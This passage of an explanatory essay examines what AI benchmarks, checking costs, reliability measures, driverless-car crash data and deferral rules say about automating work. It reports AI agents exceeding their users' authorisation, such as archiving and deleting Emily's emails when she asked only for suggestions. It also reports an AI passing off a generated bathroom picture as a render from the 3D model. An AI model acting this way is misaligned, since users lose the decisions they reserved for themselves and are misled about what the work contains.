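A model that does well on GDPval can still do badly on the Remote Labor Index, whose projects are longer and often involve video or 3D design. Neither test covers a whole job or includes work that depends on talking to clients or colleagues. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that GPT-5 did worse when they shortened the instructions and left it to work out the context. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect models with higher scores to be more useful, but argue that the tasks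 are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI can automate entire professions.

### The cost of checking

An employer who can't tell in advance whether a machine's work is good has to pay someone to check it. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the expected cost when an expert tries the AI once, reviews the result, and does the task herself if it isn't good enough:

C = M + R + (1 − w)H

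The expected cost of trying the model first is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the cost of running the model, R is the cost of reviewing its work, H is the cost of having the expert do the task from the start, and w is the proportion of tasks on which the model's work is good enough. On average, H was $361 and R was $86. GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per task, which made it 474 times cheaper than the expert if quality and review were ignored. But it succeeded on only 39% of tasks, so the expected cost was about $307, and the expert with GPT-5 was only 1.18 times cheaper than the expert alone. The older GPT-4o succeeded on 12.5% of tasks, and trying it first cost more than not using it.

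Trying the machine first saves money only if w is greater than (M + R) / H, which is about 24% with these figures. A success rate of 74% would bring the cost down to about $181, roughly half the expert's price. If someone still reviewed everything, even a model that always succeeded would save at most about three quarters of the expert's price, because the review alone costs $86. A cheaper model would hardly help, since GPT-5 already costs so little to run. Further savings would have to come from quicker or less frequent reviews, and whether a particular review is worthwhile depends on what a mistake in that case would cost.

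The calculation understates the cost of using the expert, because it leaves out the time supervisors spend reviewing human work and assumes the expert's work is always acceptable. It also leaves out the cost of disasters, which makes the machine look cheaper than it is. Experts who looked at the tasks GPT-5 had lost rated about 3% of its results on those tasks as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. That is about two in every 100 tasks overall. If each such mistake cost $20,000 and nobody caught it, the average cost would rise by about $400 a task, which is more than the expert charges.

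For longer projects, running the model can be a significant expense. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. At a 15.8% success rate and an average price of $632.60 for human work, a client who tried the model first on every project would save money only if trying it and checking the result cost less than about $100 per project. A sensible client would instead use it for the kinds of work it does well. Mazeika and colleagues found most of the early successes in work such as audio editing, logos and report writing.

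Checking an AI's work is also harder than it looks. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was crude. A client who looked only at the picture would have accepted the work. The evaluators for the index needed about 11 minutes per project on average, but they could compare the work with a professional's version, which a client who uses an AI instead of a professional doesn't have.

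### Jobs with one task left over

Firms pay people for jobs, and a job usually contains many tasks. The United States Department of Labor's list of occupations, which Li and colleagues used, has an average of 18.5 tasks per occupation. Automating one task may not save any wages. The bakery's camera system would free 6% of each of five bakers' time, which adds up to 30% of one baker's time and isn't enough on its own to replace a baker. The system is worth its cost only if the bakers use the freed time for something valuable or the bakery can manage with four bakers.

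The wages to compare with a machine's cost are those the firm would actually stop paying, which may be much less than the pay for the hours automated. Suppose software could do nine tenths of a loan clerk's work, leaving only interviews with applicants whose papers conflict. A bank with ten clerks in one office could give all the interviews to one of them and stop paying the other nine. A branch with a single clerk would have to keep her, and having her read the files as well would cost almost nothing extra. At the extreme, automating the paperwork of a night nurse who must be present in case a patient falls saves none of her wages.

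The work left to people also limits how much the firm's output can grow. If machines take over a share s of the working time and need no time themselves, each worker can handle at most 1 / (1 − s) times as many cases, or twice as many when s is 50% and ten times as many when it is 90%.

It is uncertain how long such a task protects the job. A firm can redesign the work so that the task is no longer needed, as hotels do when they replace the reception desk with door codes. Mazeika and colleagues argue that calculators took over arithmetic but not the jobs that human calculators moved on to, whereas an AI with general cognitive skills might learn the new tasks as well. If they are right, the remaining task delays replacement only until AI can do it too, at a cost that meets the same condition.

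### Adoption by American firms

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of American businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. The figures come from a survey the bureau runs every two weeks. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that in November 2025 the bureau broadened its question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, so comparing newer figures with older ones would exaggerate growth.

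Large firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26 and that these firms accounted for 32% of employment. This fits the bank example, because a large firm can spread a set-up cost over more work. But it is weak evidence for that explanation, since a large firm also has more departments in which someone might have started using AI.

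Workers report more AI use than firms do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure for firms, about 18%, with a survey of individuals in which about 41% reported using generative AI for work. Large firms employ more people, which explains some of the gap, and some workers probably use chatbots without their employer's knowledge.

None of these figures measures replacement. A firm where one manager drafts letters with a chatbot counts as a user, just like a firm that has replaced its call centre with AI. Comparing the 15.8% of freelance projects that Fable 5 completed with the 17% to 20% of firms that use AI would therefore be a mistake. The rates of change are more informative. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in under a year, while the share of firms using AI moved by only a few percentage points in the months the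 Census Bureau reviewed. Set-up costs, checking and leftover tasks would all produce this lag, but so would firms' general slowness to adopt new technology. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. Competition from cheaper rivals may shorten the delay.

### Better and cheaper at every task

Surveys of AI researchers have applied the cost test, together with the performance test, to all work at once. AI Impacts, a research group, defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, unaided, "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition covers what machines could do, not whether people would let them do the work.

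*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey of researchers from autumn 2023. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, if science continued undisrupted. That date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The answers predate all the models tested on the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, so they are poor evidence of what researchers expect now.

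Respondents to the same survey gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. The two dates are hard to reconcile, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation. Some respondents may have pictured separate tasks when answering the first question and whole jobs, with all their coordination and exceptions, when answering the second. A 69-year gap between answers to nearly the same question is a good reason to treat both dates as rough estimates.

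## How reliable a machine must be, and how to show it

Two machines with the same average performance can fail in different ways. Suppose two lending programs each judge 90 of every 100 applications correctly. The first always fails on applicants with income from abroad, while the second fails on a different ten applications each time it runs. A bank can use the first safely by sending applicants with foreign income to a clerk, but with the second it would have to check every application. The first is more reliable in the sense that the bank knows when it will get an acceptable result.

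### Four parts of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues borrow their account of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where good average performance is not enough for certification. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and score each from 0 to 1.

Consistency is whether an agent gets the same outcome when it repeats a task. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a given task, then

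consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time. If the first completes the same 60 of 100 tasks on every run, its consistency is 1. If the second has a 60% chance of completing each task, its consistency is only 0.04. Scoring constant failure as 1 makes sense for a manager who wants to know which tasks to keep away from the machine.

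Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The changes include faulty tools, renamed data fields and reworded instructions. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when users phrase their requests differently scores 0.75.

An agent is predictable if its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it will succeed on a given task, which lets it pass doubtful cases to people. Confidence can match success on average and still be useless for this purpose. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its reports which tasks to check.

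Safety here has a narrow meaning, the frequency and severity of harmful violations:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations)

The safety score weights violations by severity, from 0.25 for the mildest to 1 for the most severe. An agent that commits a violation of the most severe kind on 1% of its tasks would still score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall score and treat it as a separate limit.

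Researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, running each task five times. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with a moderate gain in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Most models handled faulty tools well, but many did worse when someone reworded the same request. Newer models were better calibrated, but on the general tasks they were not noticeably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

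The objection that reliability will improve on its own as machines become more capable is sound for consistency when accuracy is close to perfect. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every task would have a consistency of 0.96 without any special effort. But the objection doesn't address the severity of failures, and one failure in 100 can still be a disaster. Rabanser and colleagues argue that better capability does not automatically bring reliability, and they found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The evidence for a general gap between capability and reliability is limited, because it comes from two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, and stronger models have appeared since.

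How much unreliability is acceptable depends on whether a person reviews the machine's output before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but Rabanser and colleagues consider it unacceptable where its output takes effect directly.

### Errors over many steps

Small error rates matter more when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent, and any error ruins the result, the chance of completing n steps is

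P = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. To complete 90% of such tasks, it would have to get about 99.9% of the steps right.

Real agents can do better than the formula predicts if they notice and repair their mistakes. An agent that is right on 99% of steps and repairs nine out of ten of its errors would complete about 90% of 100-step tasks. Mistakes are easier to repair in some work than in others. A programmer's agent can run a test and see that its code fails, but a bank's agent cannot recall an offer it has emailed to the wrong applicant. Agents may also do better than the formula predicts if their errors cluster. If most failures come from misreading the original instruction, an agent that reads it correctly may complete all 100 steps. The 37% figure is therefore a reason to be cautious about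 long tasks, but it is not a good estimate of how often a particular agent will succeed.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures directly how success falls as tasks get longer. It has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the tasks and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

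where t is the time a skilled person needs, b sets how steeply success falls with length, and h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. That length is the model's 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the task in human working time, and the AI itself may finish much sooner.

The estimated horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. In late 2025, METR first estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. The curve through those two values gives a 90% horizon of about seven minutes and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. The last figure is an extrapolation far beyond what the tests can support, but it shows why an employer who needs 99% reliability can't rely on the 50% horizon.

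Steadily compounding errors explain only part of the gap. If the model had been equally likely to fail in each minute of work, its 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes. The actual horizon was much shorter because the model also failed some short tasks, which suggests that tasks differ in difficulty for reasons other than length.

The estimates also depend on the tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1*, its estimate of the 50% horizon for the same model rose to 320 minutes, and a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. For the newer Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Few of the tasks are that long, and a model that completes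 nearly all of them fails too rarely to show at what task length its success rate falls. The estimates are therefore least precise for the models that employers are most likely to trust with long work.

### How much evidence a rare failure needs

Testers can estimate the rate of a common failure from a few hundred runs, but the failures that matter most are often rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do.

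People in the United States died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013, so the failure rate per mile, F, is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. A car with that rate has a probability of (1 − F)ⁿ of driving n miles without a death. To have 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than F, testers need n to be so large that a car with rate F would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

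n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for a very small F, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F. So

n ≈ 3 / F = 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to complete the test, assuming no one dies during it. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

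Estimating the death rate accurately takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that testers would have to observe about 96 deaths to know the rate to within 20%, which would take about 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as safe as human drivers. Safer cars would take even longer to test because there would be fewer deaths to count.

The same rule applies to any rare failure. To be 95% confident that its software sends money to the wrong account in fewer than one in 10,000 loans, a bank needs about 30,000 loans in a row without such a mistake. A large bank could collect this evidence in a few months while clerks check every payment. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers of driverless cars could not collect enough evidence by test driving alone before release, and would need other methods as well.

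Using past results in this way also requires the system and its use to stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini, a researcher quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), points out that the RAND calculation assumes that neither the system nor driving patterns change. A software update may make a car safer, but miles driven with the old software don't prove it. Similarly, if the bank's supplier replaces the underlying model after 29,000 clean loans, those loans don't show that the new model is as reliable.

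### Waymo's record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs the largest test of these ideas. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports the following crash rates per million miles:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
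| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row amounts to about three crashes, where average drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, and Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo counts its cars' crashes regardless of who was at fault. For the injury comparison, it raises the human figure because American drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. This correction favours Waymo, but without it the injury benchmark would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction would still be about 74%.

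The total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but Waymo doesn't claim to have shown that its cars cause fewer deaths. It says it has too few miles to test fatal crashes separately. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over this distance, too few for a useful comparison unless Waymo's cars had none. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who studies the safety of driverless vehicles, thinks the cars will have to travel a billion miles before anyone knows whether they cause fewer deaths (The New Republic, *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*). Injuries are a good substitute measure if driverless cars have roughly the same ratio of injuries to deaths as human drivers. That ratio would be different for a machine that avoided ordinary collisions but had some rare and deadly flaw.

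In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers first removed incidents too small for a person to report, such as a car scraping its underside at a car park entrance, because companies report far more of these than people do. The reduction for crashes with injuries was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

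Results by city varied more. In San Francisco the institute found only 35% fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures measure different things over different periods, and Waymo adjusts its benchmark to the districts where it drives, but the gap still shows how much the choice of measure can matter. The study is also not wholly independent, because the crash reports and mileage came from Waymo. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody else can calculate their crash rates. The institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that the cars were safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but that the federal data were not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

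Other critics object to the comparison itself, because Waymo's cars are new and carry expensive sensors, while the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who say the results mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re in which its cars, over about 25 million miles, had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models driven by people. If newer equipment explained most of the advantage, the second figure should have been much lower. The study is a reasonable answer to the objection, although Waymo took part in it and recent models do not all have equally good braking systems.

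The critics have a stronger case when they question how far the results extend. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and Waymo says that its cities have no appreciable snowfall. Remote staff also help the cars in confusing situations, so the record is evidence for cars with that support, not for the software alone. Koopman adds, according to Infobae, that aggregate figures can serve as publicity and draw attention away from unusual cases and traffic jams. The evidence strongly supports letting Waymo's service operate where it already does, but a service in a snowy city or one run by another company would need its own evidence.

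### How safe is safe enough

Regulators and the public hold different machines to very different standards of reliability, and aviation's are among the strictest. American regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues. By the rule of three, demonstrating this with 95% confidence through flight tests alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years for 1,000 aircraft in constant flight. Engineers therefore rely heavily on analysing the design. If two separate systems each fail once in 100,000 hours and either is enough to keep the aircraft safe, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours, provided the failures are independent. Two copies of one AI model would probably misread the same unusual situation in the same way, so the second would add little protection.

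Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) describes general agreement that driverless cars must perform better than a human driver. This standard is much lower than aviation's. At 25 miles per hour, the human fatality rate works out to about one death per 3.7 million hours of driving, some 270 times the rate in aviation's target. The comparison is rough, because the aviation target concerns equipment failures and the road figure includes every cause.

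The human average is a sensible minimum for a regulator who wants fewer deaths overall. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes an argument for accepting cars less safe than that at first, since they might then improve sooner and save more lives in the long run. It also describes the risk that public anger after a crash could stop the industry. Two companies have already shut down their programmes after crashes, Uber after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018 and Cruise after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian in 2023.

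Surveys suggest that most people want machines to be safer than the average human. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) reports that respondents in China would tolerate self-driving vehicles only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. In three studies with 4,566 participants, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found that people were reluctant to use driverless cars unless the cars met extremely high safety standards. They attributed this partly to a general distrust of algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average.

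That belief is often mistaken, but the demand is not always irrational. Suppose drunk or reckless people do a tenth of all driving and crash five times as often per mile as everyone else. The average crash rate is then 1.4 times that of a careful driver, who would increase her own risk by 40% if she switched to a machine that only matched the average. Everyone, not only careful drivers, also has a reason to want a higher standard, because a flaw in shared software can cause the same mistake in thousands of cars on the same day, whereas one person's bad habit affects one car. Neither argument justifies waiting for perfection, because human drivers keep killing people in the meantime.

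Before Waymo releases new software, it decides whether its cars are safe enough by making a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is reasonable. It then uses crash figures to check whether the argument was right. A bank can do the same before it lets software approve loans alone, by stating which failures it expects, how often it expects them, and what failure rate would make it stop using the software.

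### Staying within granted authority

A machine can also complete its task well and still exceed its permissions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, give the example of Emily, who asks an AI agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes the list but also archives several threads and deletes some promotions. She loses nothing important. The agent would pass a test that measures only completion and harm, although Emily had kept the decision for herself.

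The researchers, at Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and turned them into 286 tasks. For each task, they defined what counted as completing it and which actions would exceed the user's authorisation. They left those actions technically possible but made sure the agent could finish without them. They ran four models on the tasks, in three software frameworks and at two levels of reasoning effort, for 6,864 runs in all.

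Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one setup of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3, a Chinese model. It was almost the same, 19.1%, among runs where the agent completed the task. More reasoning effort didn't lower the rate overall. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures in the task (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so defences against attackers would leave much of the problem unsolved.

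Zhang and colleagues say that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them, which goes too far as a forecast for everyday use. They built the tasks from known cases of overstepping and included pressures that might cause it, so the rate for routine requests could well be lower. But they may also have understated the rate, because they counted only the actions they had specified in advance and used short tasks. Longer work would give agents more opportunities to overstep.

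Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the software and the type of work. This doesn't prove that asking helped, because the agents may have asked more often in tasks where the limits were easier to see. Also, unlike a busy clerk, the simulated user always replied and never tired of questions.

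Users can't be expected to catch every failure. *Babysitting AI Agents*, a study of 73 experienced users, found that they considered the more severe failures harder to notice. An employer can prevent some failures by limiting access, since an agent without permission to delete emails cannot delete any. But an agent whose job includes archiving some emails needs permission to archive, so the employer has to rely on it to archive only the right ones.

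According to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, this kind of unreliability led OpenAI in September 2026 to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. An employer would likewise keep a loan officer from approving loans if she judged borrowers well but sometimes signed loans above her limit.

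But a developer's tests can't show that a model is reliable enough for every customer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's own framework and 18.9% in Anthropic's. A bank that connects a model to its own tools and records needs to test that new combination before letting it commit money.

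## Rules for handing over a single decision

A bank can let software decide the clear loan applications and pass the doubtful ones to a clerk. Engineers call this deferral, or rejection, because the software rejects the case instead of deciding it. The bank needs a rule for how doubtful a case has to be before a clerk sees it.

### Chow's rule

The engineer C. K. Chow gave the standard rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. A machine that answers will sometimes be wrong, while deferring costs something every time. The machine should therefore answer only when the expected cost of an error is lower than the cost of deferral:

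p × L < D, or p < D / L

Here p is the probability that the machine's answer in this case is wrong, L is the loss from an error, and D is the loss from deferral. The rule depends on L and D only through their ratio.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example of a yes-or-no question where the penalty for deferring is a fifth of the penalty for an error. The machine answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" if it is below 20%, and defers in between. It gives the same answer at 88% as at 96%, so engineers can build such a system without estimating exact probabilities, as long as it places each case in the correct range. If the penalty for deferring is at least half the penalty for an error, the machine should never defer on a yes-or-no question, because even a coin toss is wrong only half the time.

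People make mistakes too, so the cost of deferral has to include the reviewer's errors. If a review costs R and the reviewer is wrong with probability q, then D = R + qL, and the rule becomes

p < q + R / L

Suppose an error costs $1,000, a review costs $20, and the reviewer is wrong 2% of the time. Sending a decision to the reviewer costs $40 on average, $20 for the review and $20 for the reviewer's mistakes, so the machine should decide alone when its chance of error is below 4%. At 3%, the machine is less accurate than the reviewer, but letting it decide costs only $30 on average because its extra mistakes cost less than the review. As errors become more expensive, the limit falls toward the reviewer's own error rate. It is 12% if an error costs $200 and 2.02% if an error costs $100,000.

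The rule applies to each case, and applying it to the machine's average error rate instead can be expensive. Suppose the bank has 1,000 applications with the same costs, and the software sorts them by how likely it is to be wrong about each one.

| Applications | Software's error rate | Cost if the software decides | Cost if a clerk decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 1% | $7,000 | $28,000 |
| 200 | 5% | $10,000 | $8,000 |
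| 100 | 20% | $20,000 | $4,000 |

The software's average error rate is 3.7%. Because that is below 4%, a manager who looked only at the average would give it every application, at a cost of $37,000. Clerks alone would cost $40,000. If the software decides the first 700 applications and leaves the rest to clerks, the cost falls to $19,000, and there are 13 mistakes, compared with 37 for the software alone and 20 for clerks alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the average experiment showed no such advantage over the better of the person and the machine. But in nearly all the systems they studied, a person made the final choice in every case, whereas here either the software or a clerk decides each application alone.

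Lending decisions can also be wrong in two ways, which rarely cost the same. If approving a bad loan costs $10,000, refusing a good one costs $1,000, and referring an application to a clerk costs $200 in all, the software should approve when the risk of default is below 2%, refuse when it is above 80%, and refer everything in between. A bank that used one confidence threshold for both approvals and refusals would approve too many bad loans or send clerks too many applications that the software should have refused.

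The cost of deferral can also vary from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states a version of Chow's rule that allows for this, but most research assumes a constant cost, according to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021). If the only clerk who can read Portuguese payslips is on holiday, deferring an application that includes them costs more, so the software may decide it despite a higher chance of error. That is correct as a matter of cost, but the applicant may reasonably object that the standard of care in her case depends on which staff are on holiday.

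### Acting without asking

Chow's rule suits cases where the right answer is uncertain, but an assistant must often act under uncertainty about what its user wants. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, addressed this problem using the example of LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a message seemed to propose a meeting, LookOut could open the calendar and fill in the details, or leave the user alone.

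There are four possible outcomes, because the program acts or doesn't, and the user wants the action or doesn't. Let p be the probability that the user wants it, and let u stand for the value of each outcome. Acting is better when

p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted) > p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

Let b be the benefit of acting when the user wants it, u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted). Let h be the harm of acting when the user doesn't, u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). Collecting terms gives

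p × b > (1 − p) × h

p > h / (h + b)

If a wanted action does as much good as an unwanted one does harm, the program should act when the user probably wants it to. If an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the program should be at least 90% sure that the user wants the action.

The program can also ask, which has values of its own. Asking is a small nuisance whether or not the user wants the meeting. The following values, on a scale from 0 to 1, show how it changes the rule:

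| | User wants the meeting scheduled | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If the program cannot ask the user, it should act above 60%. If it can ask, it should do nothing below 40%, ask between 40% and 80%, and act above 80%. If the user is busy and finds a question more annoying, so that both values for asking fall by 0.1, asking is never the best choice, and the program should again act above 60%.

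AI agents face the same choice between acting and asking, with more at stake. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Emily's agent deleted promotional emails when she had asked only for suggestions. If deleting an unwanted email saves her one unit of effort and deleting a wanted one adds 50, the agent should be about 98% sure that an email is unwanted before deleting it without asking.

That calculation doesn't account for whether the agent had permission to act. An agent that was 99% sure of Emily's wishes would have passed Horvitz's test and still exceeded its authority. A designer could add a large penalty for overstepping, but the agent would still override her instruction if doing so were convenient enough. It is simpler to use the threshold only for actions the user has already permitted and treat the limits of that permission as fixed.

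The threshold also requires the agent to notice that it is unsure. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents may be reluctant to challenge a request because developers train them to follow instructions and they tend to please users. They want agents to recognise when a request is permitted but ambiguous enough to need human confirmation.

### Learning to defer

The worked example for Chow's rule assumed that the reviewer is wrong 2% of the time on every kind of case. Real reviewers are better at some kinds of cases than others, and some of the cases that are hard for the machine are even harder for them. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag, 2020) presents a way to train a system that accounts for these differences. The training data include both the correct answer and a human expert's answer for each case, so the system learns where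 the expert tends to go wrong.

If reviews cost nothing and all errors are equally bad, the best policy is to defer when the expert is more likely than the machine to be right about this particular case. With the costs from before, the machine should act alone when

p(x) < q(x) + R / L

where p(x) and q(x) are the machine's and the reviewer's chances of error on case x. On applications with foreign income, suppose the software is wrong 8% of the time and the clerk 12%. A fixed limit of 4% would send these applications to the clerk, at an average cost of $140 each, when the software would cost $80. On applications from farmers, suppose the software is wrong 3% of the time and the clerk 0.5%. The fixed limit would leave these with the software at $30 each, though the clerk would cost only $25.

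Mozannar and Sontag train the part of the model that answers together with the part that defers to an expert, so a model with limited capacity can concentrate on the cases it will keep. In their survey, Hendrickx and colleagues mention the same advantage for systems that combine the two parts, but note that building them takes detailed knowledge of the model and sometimes a new training method. A bank that buys its software from a supplier may therefore have to settle for adding a separate rule for when to defer.

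The larger difficulty is getting the data about people. The bank needs a record of what clerks decided on many applications of each kind, along with the correct answers, and the record goes out of date when clerks leave or gain experience. Deferral may also change clerks' error rates, because a clerk who used to see a mixture of easy and hard files now sees only hard ones, perhaps 300 a day. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) argues that tools which try and fail to automate a task fully can interfere with human expertise and sometimes undermine it. If a system is trained on how clerks worked before it was introduced, its predictions of how they work with it are likely to be wrong.

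### When the machine's confidence is wrong

Both Chow's rule and learning to defer rely on estimated probabilities, which can be wrong. Suppose the software estimates a 3% chance of error on an application when the true figure is 10%. With a limit of 4%, it decides the case itself, at an average cost of $100, when a clerk would have cost $40. An underconfident system also wastes money. If it estimates 10% when the true figure is 1%, the bank pays $40 for a clerk's decision that the software would have made at an average cost of $10. Learning to defer can go wrong in more ways, because the system may also misjudge the clerk's chance of error.

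Overconfidence is the more common complaint about current AI. Tomašev and colleagues say current models tend to be overconfident even when their facts are wrong, and that correcting this usually takes purpose-built technical solutions. But Rabanser and colleagues found newer models better calibrated, so a bank should test the system it plans to use instead of assuming it is overconfident.

Chow's rule is the best rule only if the probabilities are exact. Hendrickx and colleagues consider it inappropriate when engineers estimate the confidence scores from data, as they nearly always do. They prefer a method by Tortorella (2000), which sets the threshold using the costs and the machine's observed rates of true and false positives. In the simplest version of this idea, a bank would look at past applications to find the reported chance of error at which the software was actually wrong 4% of the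 time. If that was 1.5%, the bank would set its limit at 1.5%.

This correction works only if the software makes more mistakes on cases where it reports a higher chance of error. Even then, its confidence may be accurate for some groups and misleading for others. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer, which improved results on satellite and aerial images. Setting separate thresholds requires more data, because the bank has to observe enough mistakes in each class.

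Some models don't produce a usable probability. Hendrickx and colleagues describe two substitutes. Engineers can run several different models and defer to a person when the models disagree, or they can make small changes to a case and defer when the answer changes. For example, if the software approves a loan for an income of $41,000 but refuses it for $40,900, the case is close to the cutoff and a person should decide it.

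None of these methods deals well with a case unlike anything in the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish such novelty from ambiguity, where the available facts are consistent with more than one answer. For example, two loan applicants may have identical files though only one will repay, and training on more files like theirs would not help the software tell them apart. The software can learn from past cases to report low confidence for both applicants, but those cases can't teach it to do so for someone paid in a currency introduced after its training, and it may give a wrong answer with high confidence.

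Engineers often put a filter in front of the software that compares each new case with the training data and defers to a person any case that differs too much. Broken sensors, deliberate attempts to mislead the system and gradual changes in the world can produce such cases. The filter can't detect a relevant fact that nobody has recorded. Meehl's professor with a broken leg would pass through it, because his recorded data look like those of any other professor on a Friday evening.

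### Dhar's map and the features of a task

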